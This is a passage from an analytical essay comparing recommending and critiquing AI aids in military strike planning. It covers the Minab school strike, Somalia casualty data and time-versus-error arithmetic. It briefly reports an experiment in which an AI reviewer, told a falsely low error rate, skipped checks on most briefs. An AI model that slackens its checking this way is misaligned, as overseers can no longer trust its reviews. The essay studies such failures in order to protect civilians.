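| El Buur, Somalia, April 2018 | no civilian deaths at first, later two | about a year | The Intercept |
| Barisha, Syria, October 2019 | rejected a survivor's claim, then opened a second review | results of the second review never released | Shabibi |
| Jamaame, Somalia, November 2025 | too little evidence to link 10 to 12 reported deaths to US strikes | about 11 months | UA.News |
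| Minab, Iran, February 2026 | nothing published | nearly nine months so far | Banner and Backbone |

Investigators, lawyers and intelligence staff spend this time months later, outside the launcher's 15 minutes, so a commander in a hurry has little reason to count it. The Pentagon has not published how many people worked on these cases, but invented numbers give an idea of the scale. One investigator working full time from March to September spends about 1,200 hours. A cell that produces 300 plans a day and spends three extra minutes checking each one uses 15 hours a day. The extra checks would save as much staff time as they use if they prevented one such investigation every 80 days.

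That sum assumes that somebody investigates. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a ProPublica report that the cuts removed about 90 percent of a mission that once had around 200 people. With fewer investigators, less time is recorded as spent on missed faults.

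A bad strike can also lead to restrictions that slow every later one, such as a rule that a more senior officer must approve. Strikes in Somalia used to require near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, until the Trump administration loosened that rule in 2017. A commander who fears the return of such rules has a selfish reason to check plans carefully. But restrictions are not automatic. The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) points out that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. In Iran, US forces hit the school at Minab on the first day and struck at least 12,000 more targets in the next five weeks. The daily rate fell after the first day, but CSIS attributed this to the cost of missiles.

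### Errors in planned and hurried strikes

One would expect more errors in dynamic strikes, because officers have less time to notice them, but the available counts of civilian harm are a poor test of this. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that used Airwars data on 884 air operations. It found that strikes by the United States and its coalitions killed or wounded at least 3,336 civilians in those four countries between 2007 and May 2025, including 1,286 children. The investigators compared countries, enemy groups, presidencies and times of day, none of which shows how long planners had known about a target.

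The total is probably too low because it leaves out disputed incidents and uses the lowest estimate for each of the rest. It also combines deaths from missed faults with deaths that commanders expected and accepted, since US rules allow some. Only the deaths from missed faults are relevant to a critiquing aid.

Official counts of civilian casualties are far lower than outside estimates. The Intercept (2020) obtained AFRICOM documents that listed seven reports of attacks in Somalia in the first half of 2019, which allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. AFRICOM acknowledged no civilian casualties there for all of 2019. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007.

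Much of the gap comes from the standard of proof. AFRICOM accepts a case only if the evidence makes its responsibility more likely than not, so it rejects cases with little evidence even if the allegations are true. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which can blame the wrong force. At Jamaame, ground fighting took place around the time of the airstrikes, and the records of a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency cannot show which side killed whom.

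Single cases are a little more informative, because they include errors after long preparation and after almost none. The El Buur strike followed months of "target development", Sahan Journal reports, and the Pentagon's investigation found that staff had followed standard procedures. The brother of a woman killed in the strike had driven past the truck shortly before the explosions. He noticed mattresses and pillows in the back and, at the last second, his sister in the passenger seat with her daughter on her lap. Months of work can establish who uses a vehicle, but the passengers can change in a minute. Only a check just before the strike would have caught this error, and it would have needed a view as good as the brother's.

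In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in Barisha, Syria, when Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said that they were farm labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim, so it is disputed whether the strike was an error. If he is right, the software sped up the search for the vehicle but did not help with the slower task of identifying the people in it.

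### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame.

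The Pentagon has not released its report, so public knowledge of the investigation comes from anonymous officials who spoke mainly to Bloomberg and CNN. They agree that the target data were old. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a fence separated the school from the compound by 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes 2018 images that show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, from the Slovenian outlet 24ur, reports that the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

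The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

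The strike was almost certainly deliberate in the doctrinal sense. The target was a building that had been in the military's files for years, and the missiles hit it on a day for which General Caine said staff had planned for months or longer. Doctrine also offers commanders an optional step called target vetting, in which intelligence officials examine new imagery and debate what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". CENTCOM did vet targets before the war, but nobody has said publicly whether the vetting covered the school or what it found. The error was not corrected in the six or more years between the analyst's remark and the strike, which is far longer than any critiquing aid or plan-first rule would need.

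The last part of the process was hurried, however. Officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. According to CNN's sources, as summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), analysts could not update every record before the war and refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first. Another month might have saved the school, but updating target records is a large job. Bloomberg reports that when relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand outdated targets there. The unhurried reviews after 2019 also failed, so extra time would have helped only if somebody had used it to compare the entry with a recent picture.

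CNN also reported that the Pentagon's software for developing targets already carried alerts that the information on some targets needed rechecking, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move faster. Such an alert is a simple analytical critic, and it identified the right fault before people overrode it. They may have done so partly because much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so a warning about age could have applied to a great many targets and would not have made the school stand out. A warning that a public map shows a school at the aim point would be harder to ignore. Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had just introduced an AI effort along these lines.

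The role of AI in the strike is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes them, but also describes a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list with too little human supervision. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to detect old or conflicting intelligence, but that there is no evidence Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack.

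Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called Bloomberg's account inaccurate. The company has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

If the officials Bloomberg cited are right, staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as evidence that the data were sound. That is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders ignored alerts, unless the two reports describe different software or people. It is also unknown whether Maven ranked the school, how highly, and how long anyone spent on that entry before approving it.

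### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Airwars has also looked for the effect of AI across many strikes. Shabibi's analysis, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. Maven's image-recognition software arrived that month at an airbase that US special forces used, according to Katrina Manson's book. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

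| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is the second divided by the first. Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19 or so. The increase in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain, because with numbers this small, a gap between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would turn up by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

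Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and the administration had relaxed the near-certainty rule. It also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars cannot compare those with the rest. Some of the 153 strikes may not have used Maven.

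Even when officials mention Maven, its role in a particular death remains unclear. After a round of US strikes in Iraq, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said image recognition had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Moore was speaking about the strikes in general, so her remark does not show whether an algorithm or an analyst picked out al-Rawi's location.

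There is reason to suspect that early Maven made errors. According to Manson, the first models were right less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. A wrong detection also leads to a death only if a person acts on it.

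A Palantir spokesperson replied to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". As Shabibi concludes, the Somalia figures do not support that claim. They do not refute it either, since under looser rules the toll might have been even higher without the software.

### The human cost of delay

None of these counts include people whom a late strike fails to protect. Airwars records civilians killed by American bombs, but when an Iranian missile hits a house in the Gulf, nobody records whether it came from a launcher that a targeting cell was still checking. Supporters of faster targeting can fairly say that this omission makes caution look less harmful than it is, and the 500 ballistic missiles that Iran fired in the first four days of the war strengthen their argument.

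The two kinds of harm can be set against each other for a single check:

- Expected deaths from checking = chance the launcher fires during the check × chance the missile gets through × deaths if it does
- Expected deaths from not checking = chance the check would have found a fault that kills civilians × deaths from that fault

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check takes three minutes, the launcher has a 10 percent chance of firing a missile in that time, air defences stop nine missiles in ten, and a missile that gets through kills ten people. The delay then causes 0.1 deaths on average. Skipping the check also causes 0.1 deaths on average if one plan in a hundred has a fault that would kill ten civilians and that the check would catch. Without air defences, the average deaths from the delay rise to one, and the cell should strike at once. If the launcher has already fired its missiles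 and its crew needs hours to reload, the average deaths from the delay fall close to zero. This calculation omits the chance that the launcher escapes and fires the next day, which favours speed.

Delay can also put a target among civilians. The launcher on the open road may be parked beside a market ten minutes later, so that a careful strike kills more people than a hasty one would have. But a truck in a village may also drive out of it. Waiting until a target is easy to locate can endanger civilians too. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, told the investigators who counted the 3,336 casualties that forces may find a man more easily at night, when he is at home with his family.

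By this reasoning, the analysts who updated the records of mobile sites first, before the Iran war, made a defensible choice, because a launcher can kill people on the first day. By the same reasoning, a fixed building with an old record can wait until somebody has looked at a new picture of it. A commander could object that a headquarters empties once the first bombs fall, so a later strike would destroy only offices. That is a good reason to hurry with some buildings on the opening day, but it doesn't explain why nobody had checked them in the years before.

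## Comparing the total time of the two designs

To compare the designs fairly, a cell has to count all the time from starting work on a target to having a checked plan ready for approval. The DASH trials timed only how long it took to make plans, so any total rests partly on assumptions, but simple arithmetic can show which assumptions decide the result.

### The formulas

A cell with a recommending aid waits for the software, reviews its plan and sometimes corrects it:

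- Recommending time = software's planning time + review time + (share of plans that are faulty × share of faults caught × correction time)

A cell that plans first and has a critiquing aid makes its own plan, has the software check it, and revises it where needed:

- Critiquing time = human planning time + critique time + (share of plans that are faulty × share of faults flagged × revision time) + (false alarms per plan × time to dismiss each)

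Officers *catch* a fault when they notice it during review, and a critic *flags* a fault when it reports one. Multiplying by these shares gives an average time per plan. If 30 plans in 100 are faulty and officers catch 70 percent of the faults, they correct 21 plans, and the formula averages the time spent on those corrections over all 100. *Revision time* is the time officers need to repair a plan they made themselves, which should be short because they already know the plan. A *false alarm* is a reported fault that doesn't exist. Critique time covers only the software's checking, because revision time includes reading a correct criticism.

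Both formulas omit approval, which should take about the same time with either design. They also assume that officers build their plans on the software's own screens and don't have to type them in again.

A missed fault adds no time to either total, so each total needs a second number beside it:

- Missed faults = share of plans that are faulty × share of faults that nobody catches

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that any claim about time saved should come with such a number. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

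*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), applied a formula much like the first one to office work. It added the software's time, the time a professional took to review its work, and the time to redo the task whenever that work fell short. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do each of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review the software's work. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a professional, but only 1.12 times as fast with reviewing and redoing included.

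Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out the chance that the professional's own work is bad and the cost of catastrophic mistakes. A comparison for targeting has to account for bad human work, since more than half of the human options in DASH-3 were faulty.

### A worked example

The example below combines four measured values from the DASH trials with assumptions about everything else.

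| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software's planning time | 1 minute | measured in DASH-3 (under a minute) |
| Human planning time | 19 minutes | measured in DASH-3 |
| Human plans that are faulty | 52% | measured in DASH-3 |
| Software's plans that are faulty | 30% | measured in DASH-2, one company's tool |
| Review time | 3 minutes | assumed |
| Faults that officers catch or the critic flags | 70% | assumed |
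| Correction time for a faulty software plan | 19 minutes | assumed: people start again from nothing |
| Revision time for the cell's own plan | 5 minutes | assumed |
| False alarms | 0.2 per plan, 1 minute each | assumed |
| Critique time | a few seconds, rounded to 0 | assumed |

The DASH-2 tool only matched weapons to targets, and the best tool in DASH-3 was faulty only 3 percent of the time. The example uses the worse figure and assumes that people always start again from scratch, and both choices put the recommending aid at a disadvantage.

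- Recommending = 1 + 3 + (0.30 × 0.70 × 19) = 8 minutes
- Critiquing = 19 + 0 + (0.52 × 0.70 × 5) + (0.2 × 1) = 21 minutes

Missed faults remain in 9 percent of plans (0.30 × 0.30) with the recommending aid and 16 percent (0.52 × 0.30) with the critiquing aid. On these numbers, the recommending aid is faster and safer.

The tool's speed advantage is much smaller than the trial suggests, though. DASH-3 compared 19 minutes with less than one, whereas the total times here are 21 minutes and 8. Even a flawless tool would take 4 minutes, because somebody has to read its plan. Review time soon matters more than software speed, because cutting software time from one minute to the eight seconds reported for DASH-2 would save less than a minute per plan.

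The critic takes only 2 of the 21 minutes, and it reduces the share of faulty plans from 52 to 16 percent. That is about five and a half minutes of work for each faulty plan it fixes. Nearly all of the extra time comes from planning first.

A critic can sometimes make up for the time it adds. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checked rewritten software before slower automatic tests. The reviewer added 5.6 seconds to each sound piece of code and saved 8.8 seconds on each faulty one, so it saved time overall only if more than about 39 percent of the pieces were faulty. That threshold depends on how slow the later tests were and doesn't carry over to strike plans. But if a senior officer would otherwise find the faults at approval and send the plans back, a critic that found them earlier could save more than two minutes.

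The 9 percent figure for missed faults is too low in one respect, because the formula treats every corrected plan as sound, as Lijo's model also does. In the example, people redo 21 of every 100 plans by hand, and in DASH-3 people working by hand produced faulty options 52 percent of the time. At that rate, about 11 of the 21 new plans would also be faulty, and missed faults would rise to 20 percent, which is worse than the critiquing design. An officer who has just rejected a plan for using the wrong sensor is unlikely to choose that sensor again, but can still get a missile's range wrong. Running the redone plans through a critic would reduce missed faults to about 12 percent and add less than half a minute to the average time.

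### When the speed advantage disappears

With a 3-minute review, the two designs take equally long if the cell redoes about 90 percent of the software's plans. Bad software alone cannot cause this. If every plan were faulty and officers caught 70 percent of the faults, they would redo 70 percent of the plans and average 17 minutes, still less than 21. They would miss the faults in the other 30 percent. Officers would redo 90 percent only if they were much better at catching faults or also rejected sound plans.

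The advantage also disappears if review takes about 16 minutes. An officer who spends that long on a plan that takes 19 minutes to make is nearly planning the strike independently. A shorter review can also remove the advantage if the cell redoes enough of the plans. With an 8-minute review, for example, the two designs take the same total time when the cell redoes 63 percent of the plans.

The most useful number to measure is therefore review time as a share of planning time. Evidence from other tasks puts it almost anywhere:

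- Officers took 2 percent as long to review and edit CADET's schedules as staff took to write them by hand. If that held for strike plans, the recommending design would take under 2 minutes in total.
- Professionals in the GDPval study took 27 percent as long to review a piece of work as to produce one. That would mean a 5-minute review and a total of about 10 minutes.
- Hurried people in the alien puzzles took 93 percent as long with the aid's answer in front of them as with no aid. That would mean a total of about 19 minutes, only 2 less than critiquing.

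The CADET and puzzle times already include any reworking, so neither total needs a separate correction time. The CADET figure is probably too low for a strike, because people had already chosen the plan that the software filled in. The puzzle figure may be too high, because a strike plan has many parts that officers can check without working them out from scratch.

The Air Force may already have better data. Henley writes that a research unit recorded operators' performance and workload in DASH-2, and Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes similar workload measurements in a later trial.

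The gap also narrows if people plan faster than the example assumes. If the 19 minutes in DASH-3 covered three options instead of one, recommending would take about 5 minutes in total and critiquing about 8. If a cell can make a plan in about 3 minutes, perhaps because staff prepared most of it days earlier, the two designs take the same time.

### What a deadline does to the averages

If the cell has 10 minutes for planning, the recommending design in the example exceeds that limit on 21 of every 100 plans, even though it averages 8 minutes. Those 21 plans are ready only after 23 minutes because the cell starts again. The other 79 are ready after 4 minutes because the officers find nothing wrong.

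| Minutes available for planning | Recommended plans ready | Critiqued plans ready |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | none |
| 15 | 79% | none |
| 20 | 79% | 64% |
| 25 | all | all |

For the 10-minute window, the 100 recommended plans divide as follows:

- 70 are sound and on time.
- 9 are on time but have a fault that nobody noticed.
- 21 have a fault that officers caught but can't correct before the window closes.

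The officers can drop those 21 targets or strike on plans they know to be faulty. If they always strike, 30 strikes in 100 go ahead on a faulty plan, as many as with no review, and the strikes happen 3 minutes later. With a deadline this short, review protects people only if the commander is willing to let some targets go. The right choice depends on the fault and on how many people the launcher is likely to kill if it gets away. If the weapon's sensor can't see through cloud, the bomb may miss, whereas a clinic inside the blast area is a reason to stop.

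If the 19 minutes is treated as fixed, the critiquing design has no plan ready at 10 minutes, or at the launcher's 15. But some crews and some problems will be quicker, and crews who know they have 10 minutes may produce something in that time, probably with more faults than the 52 percent measured in DASH-3. The design would therefore have few plans ready in time, and their quality is unknown.

Correction time matters much more with a deadline than without one. In the 10-minute case, 6 minutes remain after the review. If officers can repair a faulty plan in 5 minutes instead of starting again, the average time falls only from 8 minutes to 5, but the share of targets with a sound plan on time rises from 70 to 91 percent. A 7-minute repair would miss the deadline, so the share would stay at 70 percent.

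Quick repairs may be realistic. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Claude said of DASH-2 that a plan might need "just a little bit more" to become viable. In his example, the software chose an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. Swapping the weapon could take a minute or two if the same jet carries a satellite-guided bomb. If it doesn't, the cell needs another jet and has to change the fuel and timing.

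The officers could also ask the software for another plan. That takes 4 more minutes, including review, so the second plan is ready in minute 8. If faults in the first and second plans were independent, about 85 targets in 100 would get a sound plan on time, 11 would get a faulty one, and 4 would be left with a known fault and no time to fix it. But if the software chose the wrong weapon because it had no weather data, it will probably make the same choice again. Repeated attempts can even waste time when the software is poor. In GDPval, professionals preferred GPT-4o's work to a human expert's only 12.5 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that trying GPT-4o once and then doing the job by hand was somewhat slower than using no AI, and that trying it repeatedly took more than twice as long.

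### Staff for 500 targets a day

A load of 500 targets a day is demanding but realistic for one air force. It is the top of the range that CSIS gave for the American pace in the 2026 Iran campaign, and Airwars estimated that Israel struck about as many a day at the start. If every target needs its own plan and a cell works on one plan at a time:

- Critiquing: 500 × 21 minutes = 175 hours of work a day, or about 7 cells working round the clock
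- Recommending: 500 × 8 minutes = 67 hours of work a day, or about 3 cells

The exact figures are 7.3 cells with critiquing and 2.8 with the other design, so seven cells using critiquing would fall behind by about 20 targets a day unless an eighth were added. If one plan covers several targets, both designs need proportionally fewer cells.

If each cell has four officers on each of two 12-hour shifts, eight cells need 64 officers and three cells need 24. The 40 extra officers would have been about 2 percent of the staff at the 2003 air operations centre, but twice the number in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell. There may also be too few trained officers to fill the posts.

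The total time per day doesn't show whether a cell can start on each target soon enough. Three cells with recommending aids would be busy 92 percent of the time. If targets turned up at random through the day, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about half an hour before any cell started on a new one, twice the launcher's whole planning time. A fourth cell would cut the average wait to under 3 minutes. Commanders could instead put fleeting targets at the front of the queue and let buildings wait, which has no drawback as long as somebody correctly judges which targets are fleeting.

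### Other fault rates

Of the measured inputs, the fault rates are the most likely to be wrong for a real cell, so the table varies them and keeps every other value from the example.

| Faulty software plans | Faulty human plans | Recommending: time | Recommending: missed faults | Critiquing: time | Critiquing: missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52% | 8 minutes | 9% | 21 minutes | 16% |
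| 3% | 52% | 4 minutes | 1% | 21 minutes | 16% |
| 60% | 52% | 12 minutes | 18% | 21 minutes | 16% |
| 30% | 20% | 8 minutes | 9% | 20 minutes | 6% |

The recommending design is faster in every row. With the best DASH-3 tool it is also far safer, so the case for planning first is very weak unless the 97 percent figure fails to hold outside the trial. With worse software (third row) or more skilled planners (fourth row), the critiquing design misses fewer faults, so the targeting cell has to choose between speed and safety.

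Lijo suggests stating that choice as the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. In the fourth row, recommending saves 12 minutes per plan and misses 3 more faults per 100 plans, so it saves about 400 minutes, or six to seven hours, for each extra missed fault. The third row gives nearly the same figure. Recommending therefore saves staff time overall only if a missed fault takes less time than that to deal with afterwards. Sending another jet to a bridge might take less, but investigating a strike on a school takes hundreds of times longer, and saved planning time cannot make up for the deaths.

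The assumption that reviewing officers catch 70 percent of faults may favour the recommending aid. Officers who have forgotten parts of their briefing, as crews in DASH-3 had, can't easily spot a wrong missile range in the software's plan, but a critic can look it up. If officers caught fewer than about 48 percent of the software's faults while the critic still caught 70 percent, the recommending design would miss more faults than the critiquing design, even with the original fault rates. In the alien puzzles, hurried people who saw the aid's answer first copied all but 41 percent of its faulty answers. Officers who caught only 41 percent of faults would let through 18 faulty plans in 100, compared with 16 for the critiquing design. The recommending design would also look faster than before, at about 6 minutes.

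A cell can spend some of the saved time on a longer review. Lijo borrows a rule from the theory of searching for hidden objects, by which each further minute finds the same share of what remains. If 3 minutes catch 70 percent of faults, then 6 minutes catch 91 percent and 1 minute catches 33 percent. The 6-minute review gives a total of 12 minutes and 3 percent missed faults, so it takes less time than critiquing and misses fewer faults. The 1-minute review gives a total of 4 minutes and 20 percent missed faults. Officers tire and lose concentration, so the longer review would probably catch fewer faults than this.

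### Where the model misleads

The formulas treat the share of faults caught as a property of the officers, but it also depends on what they believe about the software. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they put the rate at 3 percent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was software acting on costs given in its instructions, so the result is only suggestive for people. But officers who had read that the best DASH-3 tool was 97 percent viable, and then received the weaker tool from DASH-2, would underestimate its fault rate by the same factor of ten.

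The model also counts all faults equally. A plan that runs a jet short of fuel and a plan that hits a clinic each add one to the total. A critic is better suited to finding the fuel problem, while people who planned first may be more likely to notice the clinic. So 16 percent missed faults under critiquing could do more or less harm than 9 percent under recommending. The DASH figures can't show which, because they cover only whether a plan was viable.

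The largest distortion comes from faults that the checker can't catch because the checker and the planner rely on the same wrong information. Multiplying the share of faulty plans by the share of faults missed assumes that the checker has a fair chance of catching every fault, which is false when the software, the officers and the critic all use the same out-of-date list of protected places. Suppose 5 plans in 100 have a fault of this kind, and that the original 30 and 52 percent include them. The share of plans with a missed fault then rises from 9 to about 13 percent with recommending and from 16 to 19 percent with critiquing. Both designs also get slightly faster, because nobody spends time correcting these faults. Recommending falls from 8.0 minutes to 7.3, so a cell that judged its tools only by time would record an improvement.

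## Ways to fit critiquing into fast targeting

In the worked example, officers spent 19 of the 21 minutes making their own plan and about 2 dealing with the critic. A cell that has 15 minutes to plan against a launcher and wants to use a critic therefore has to shorten the planning itself. It can ask people to do less work, or to do it before the launcher appears.

### What militaries have built

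Past military projects fit the view that critiquing suits only deliberate targeting. Canada's defence research agency, for which Irandoust wrote, set out to build a critic for courses of action. *The Estimate Process* (Bélanger, 2006) describes the first phase, in which scientists watched staff plan during exercises and courses and had four officers work through two scenarios. The project concentrated on the operational level, where staff plan campaigns that combine land, sea and air forces. Canadian doctrine has a shortened process for crises, but even a shortened campaign plan takes far more work than planning a strike on one truck.

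Canadian staff test each course of action by asking whether it achieves the mission, whether the forces exist to carry it out, whether it is worth the risk, and whether it complies with doctrine and law. An analytical critic could do much of the checking on forces, doctrine and law in seconds. The commander would still judge whether a strike is worth the risk.

In *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base*, Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues describe a larger American effort that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded from 1997 to 1999. Several teams built critics for what DARPA called "hasty candidate plans" for ground combat. Despite the word "hasty", these were outline plans for whole brigades, which staff had to enter as a sketch and a text in restricted English. One critic, Disciple-COA, compared plans with the Army's principles of war. It praised one plan because the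 main attack had 10.6 times the enemy's strength at the decisive point, compared with a recommended 3 times.

Graders compared the critics' answers with model answers in July 1999, and Disciple-COA did best of the four systems. Nobody timed a staff working with and without it. A slide from George Mason University, where the Disciple-COA team worked, describes the critic as "not there yet" and says it generated too many answers. An officer with 15 minutes doesn't have time to read a page of comments about the principles of war.

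In August 1999, four officers with no experience of building such systems received about 16 hours of training. Each then spent around three hours teaching Disciple-COA to critique plans against two further principles, adding 26 rules. If officers can add checks that quickly, a headquarters could update its critiquing system overnight when the rules of engagement change. The officers did have help, since the system already contained the military vocabulary and the researchers gave them an outline of the reasoning. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Course of Action Analysis* describes SHAKEN, another system that captured experts' knowledge for critiquing courses of action.

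None of these projects tried to critique a plan within minutes, so they are weak evidence that it can't work.

### A critic that watches the plan take shape

A critic can follow the officers' work on the screen and report only faults. Irandoust quotes Silverman, who thought cockpits and control rooms well suited to silent critics of this kind. When an officer assigns two jets to the launcher, the software checks their fuel and warns the officer only if the jets don't have enough.

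As with the validator for students' plans, any time saved comes mainly from catching mistakes early. Irandoust cites a study of designers who had to call up their critic themselves and often did so only when repairs were no longer practical. In a strike plan, the best time for a warning is right after the choice of aircraft, because most of the plan depends on it.

Crews would still need most of their planning time with this design. If crews in DASH-3 spent a quarter of their 19 minutes on work they later had to redo (an invented share), a perfect watching critic would cut planning to about 14 minutes, which is barely inside the launcher's window and too long for a cell that has only 10 minutes.

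The critic also has to track what the officers are working on. Silverman pointed out that command work is continuous, and nobody announces that one problem is finished and the next has begun. If an officer switches between two launchers, the critic may check the jets for one against the position of the other. Giving each target its own window on the screen would solve much of this, but the critic would still have no record of what officers had agreed over the radio.

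People do more of their own thinking with this design than with any other short form, but the warnings can still mislead them. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator choose where to land when they could not reach their destination. Every pilot had a table of nearby airports. Eight had only the table, and eight also got recommendations once the emergency began. Another eight had continuous support, in which the software marked possible problems in yellow or red throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. The last eight had continuous support and then recommendations.

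In one scenario, Hamburg's airport closed and the software favoured nearby Hanover, without accounting for other flights diverting there and filling the airport. One of the eight pilots with only the table chose Hanover without considering this traffic, compared with six of those given recommendations, four of those given continuous support and three of those given both. Only the difference between the table-only and recommendation groups is too large to attribute to chance.

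The four pilots with continuous support had no recommendation to copy. Zhang and colleagues think that red marks on slightly wet runways at other airports, including Berlin, pushed pilots towards Hanover, although many of the pilots considered the wet runways harmless. A false alarm in a targeting cell could likewise steer officers from a good approach to a worse one without warnings. A watching critic therefore needs a high threshold for reporting faults, so it will miss some.

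### Plans prepared and critiqued in advance

For on-call targets, planners and a critic can finish their work before the launcher appears, and the cell then only has to confirm that the plan is still valid. If confirming it takes 3 minutes, the time assumed for reviewing a recommended plan, even a 10-minute window is long enough.

The pilots with continuous support prepared similarly, working out where they would land if something went wrong. In the most urgent scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. Pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone. Many of the pilots with both had already settled on Casablanca, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while those with recommendations alone had to check it from scratch. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a gap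 this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, and continuous support alone saved no time in that scenario.

Preparation helped less in the other two scenarios. After an engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, so they had to reorient before choosing an airport. When Hamburg closed, pilots had prepared for an urgent landing but needed a convenient airport near their destination. A strike plan can become outdated in the same ways, for instance if the jets have left to refuel or the launcher appears 30 kilometres from the expected road.

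Prepared plans also take staff time that may be wasted. If a cell uses one plan in five, it spends 105 minutes on planning and critiquing for every strike. It can spare that time in a quiet week, but not when it already has several hundred targets a day.

The main loss of protection is for people who weren't at the target when the cell made the plan, like the passengers in the truck at El Buur, so somebody still has to look at the target just before the strike.

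### One judgement in place of a whole plan

A cell can let software choose the aircraft, weapons and timing, and ask an officer only to judge from the live video what the object is and who is near it. The officer judges this before seeing the software's label or plan. Staff got one of these two judgments wrong in the cases of the school at Minab and the truck at El Buur.

If this takes a minute, the recommending cell in the worked example needs 9 minutes instead of 8. The cell could instead spend that minute on more ordinary review. Suppose, as before, that 5 plans in 100 contain a fault from shared data that ordinary review can't catch, such as an out-of-date list of protected places. If the question catches half of those, missed faults fall from about 13 to 10 per 100 plans. By the search rule that Lijo borrowed, an extra minute of ordinary review has about the same effect. But the question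 is the better use of the minute, because it can reveal a clinic missing from the list, while ordinary review would mostly find problems such as a lack of fuel.

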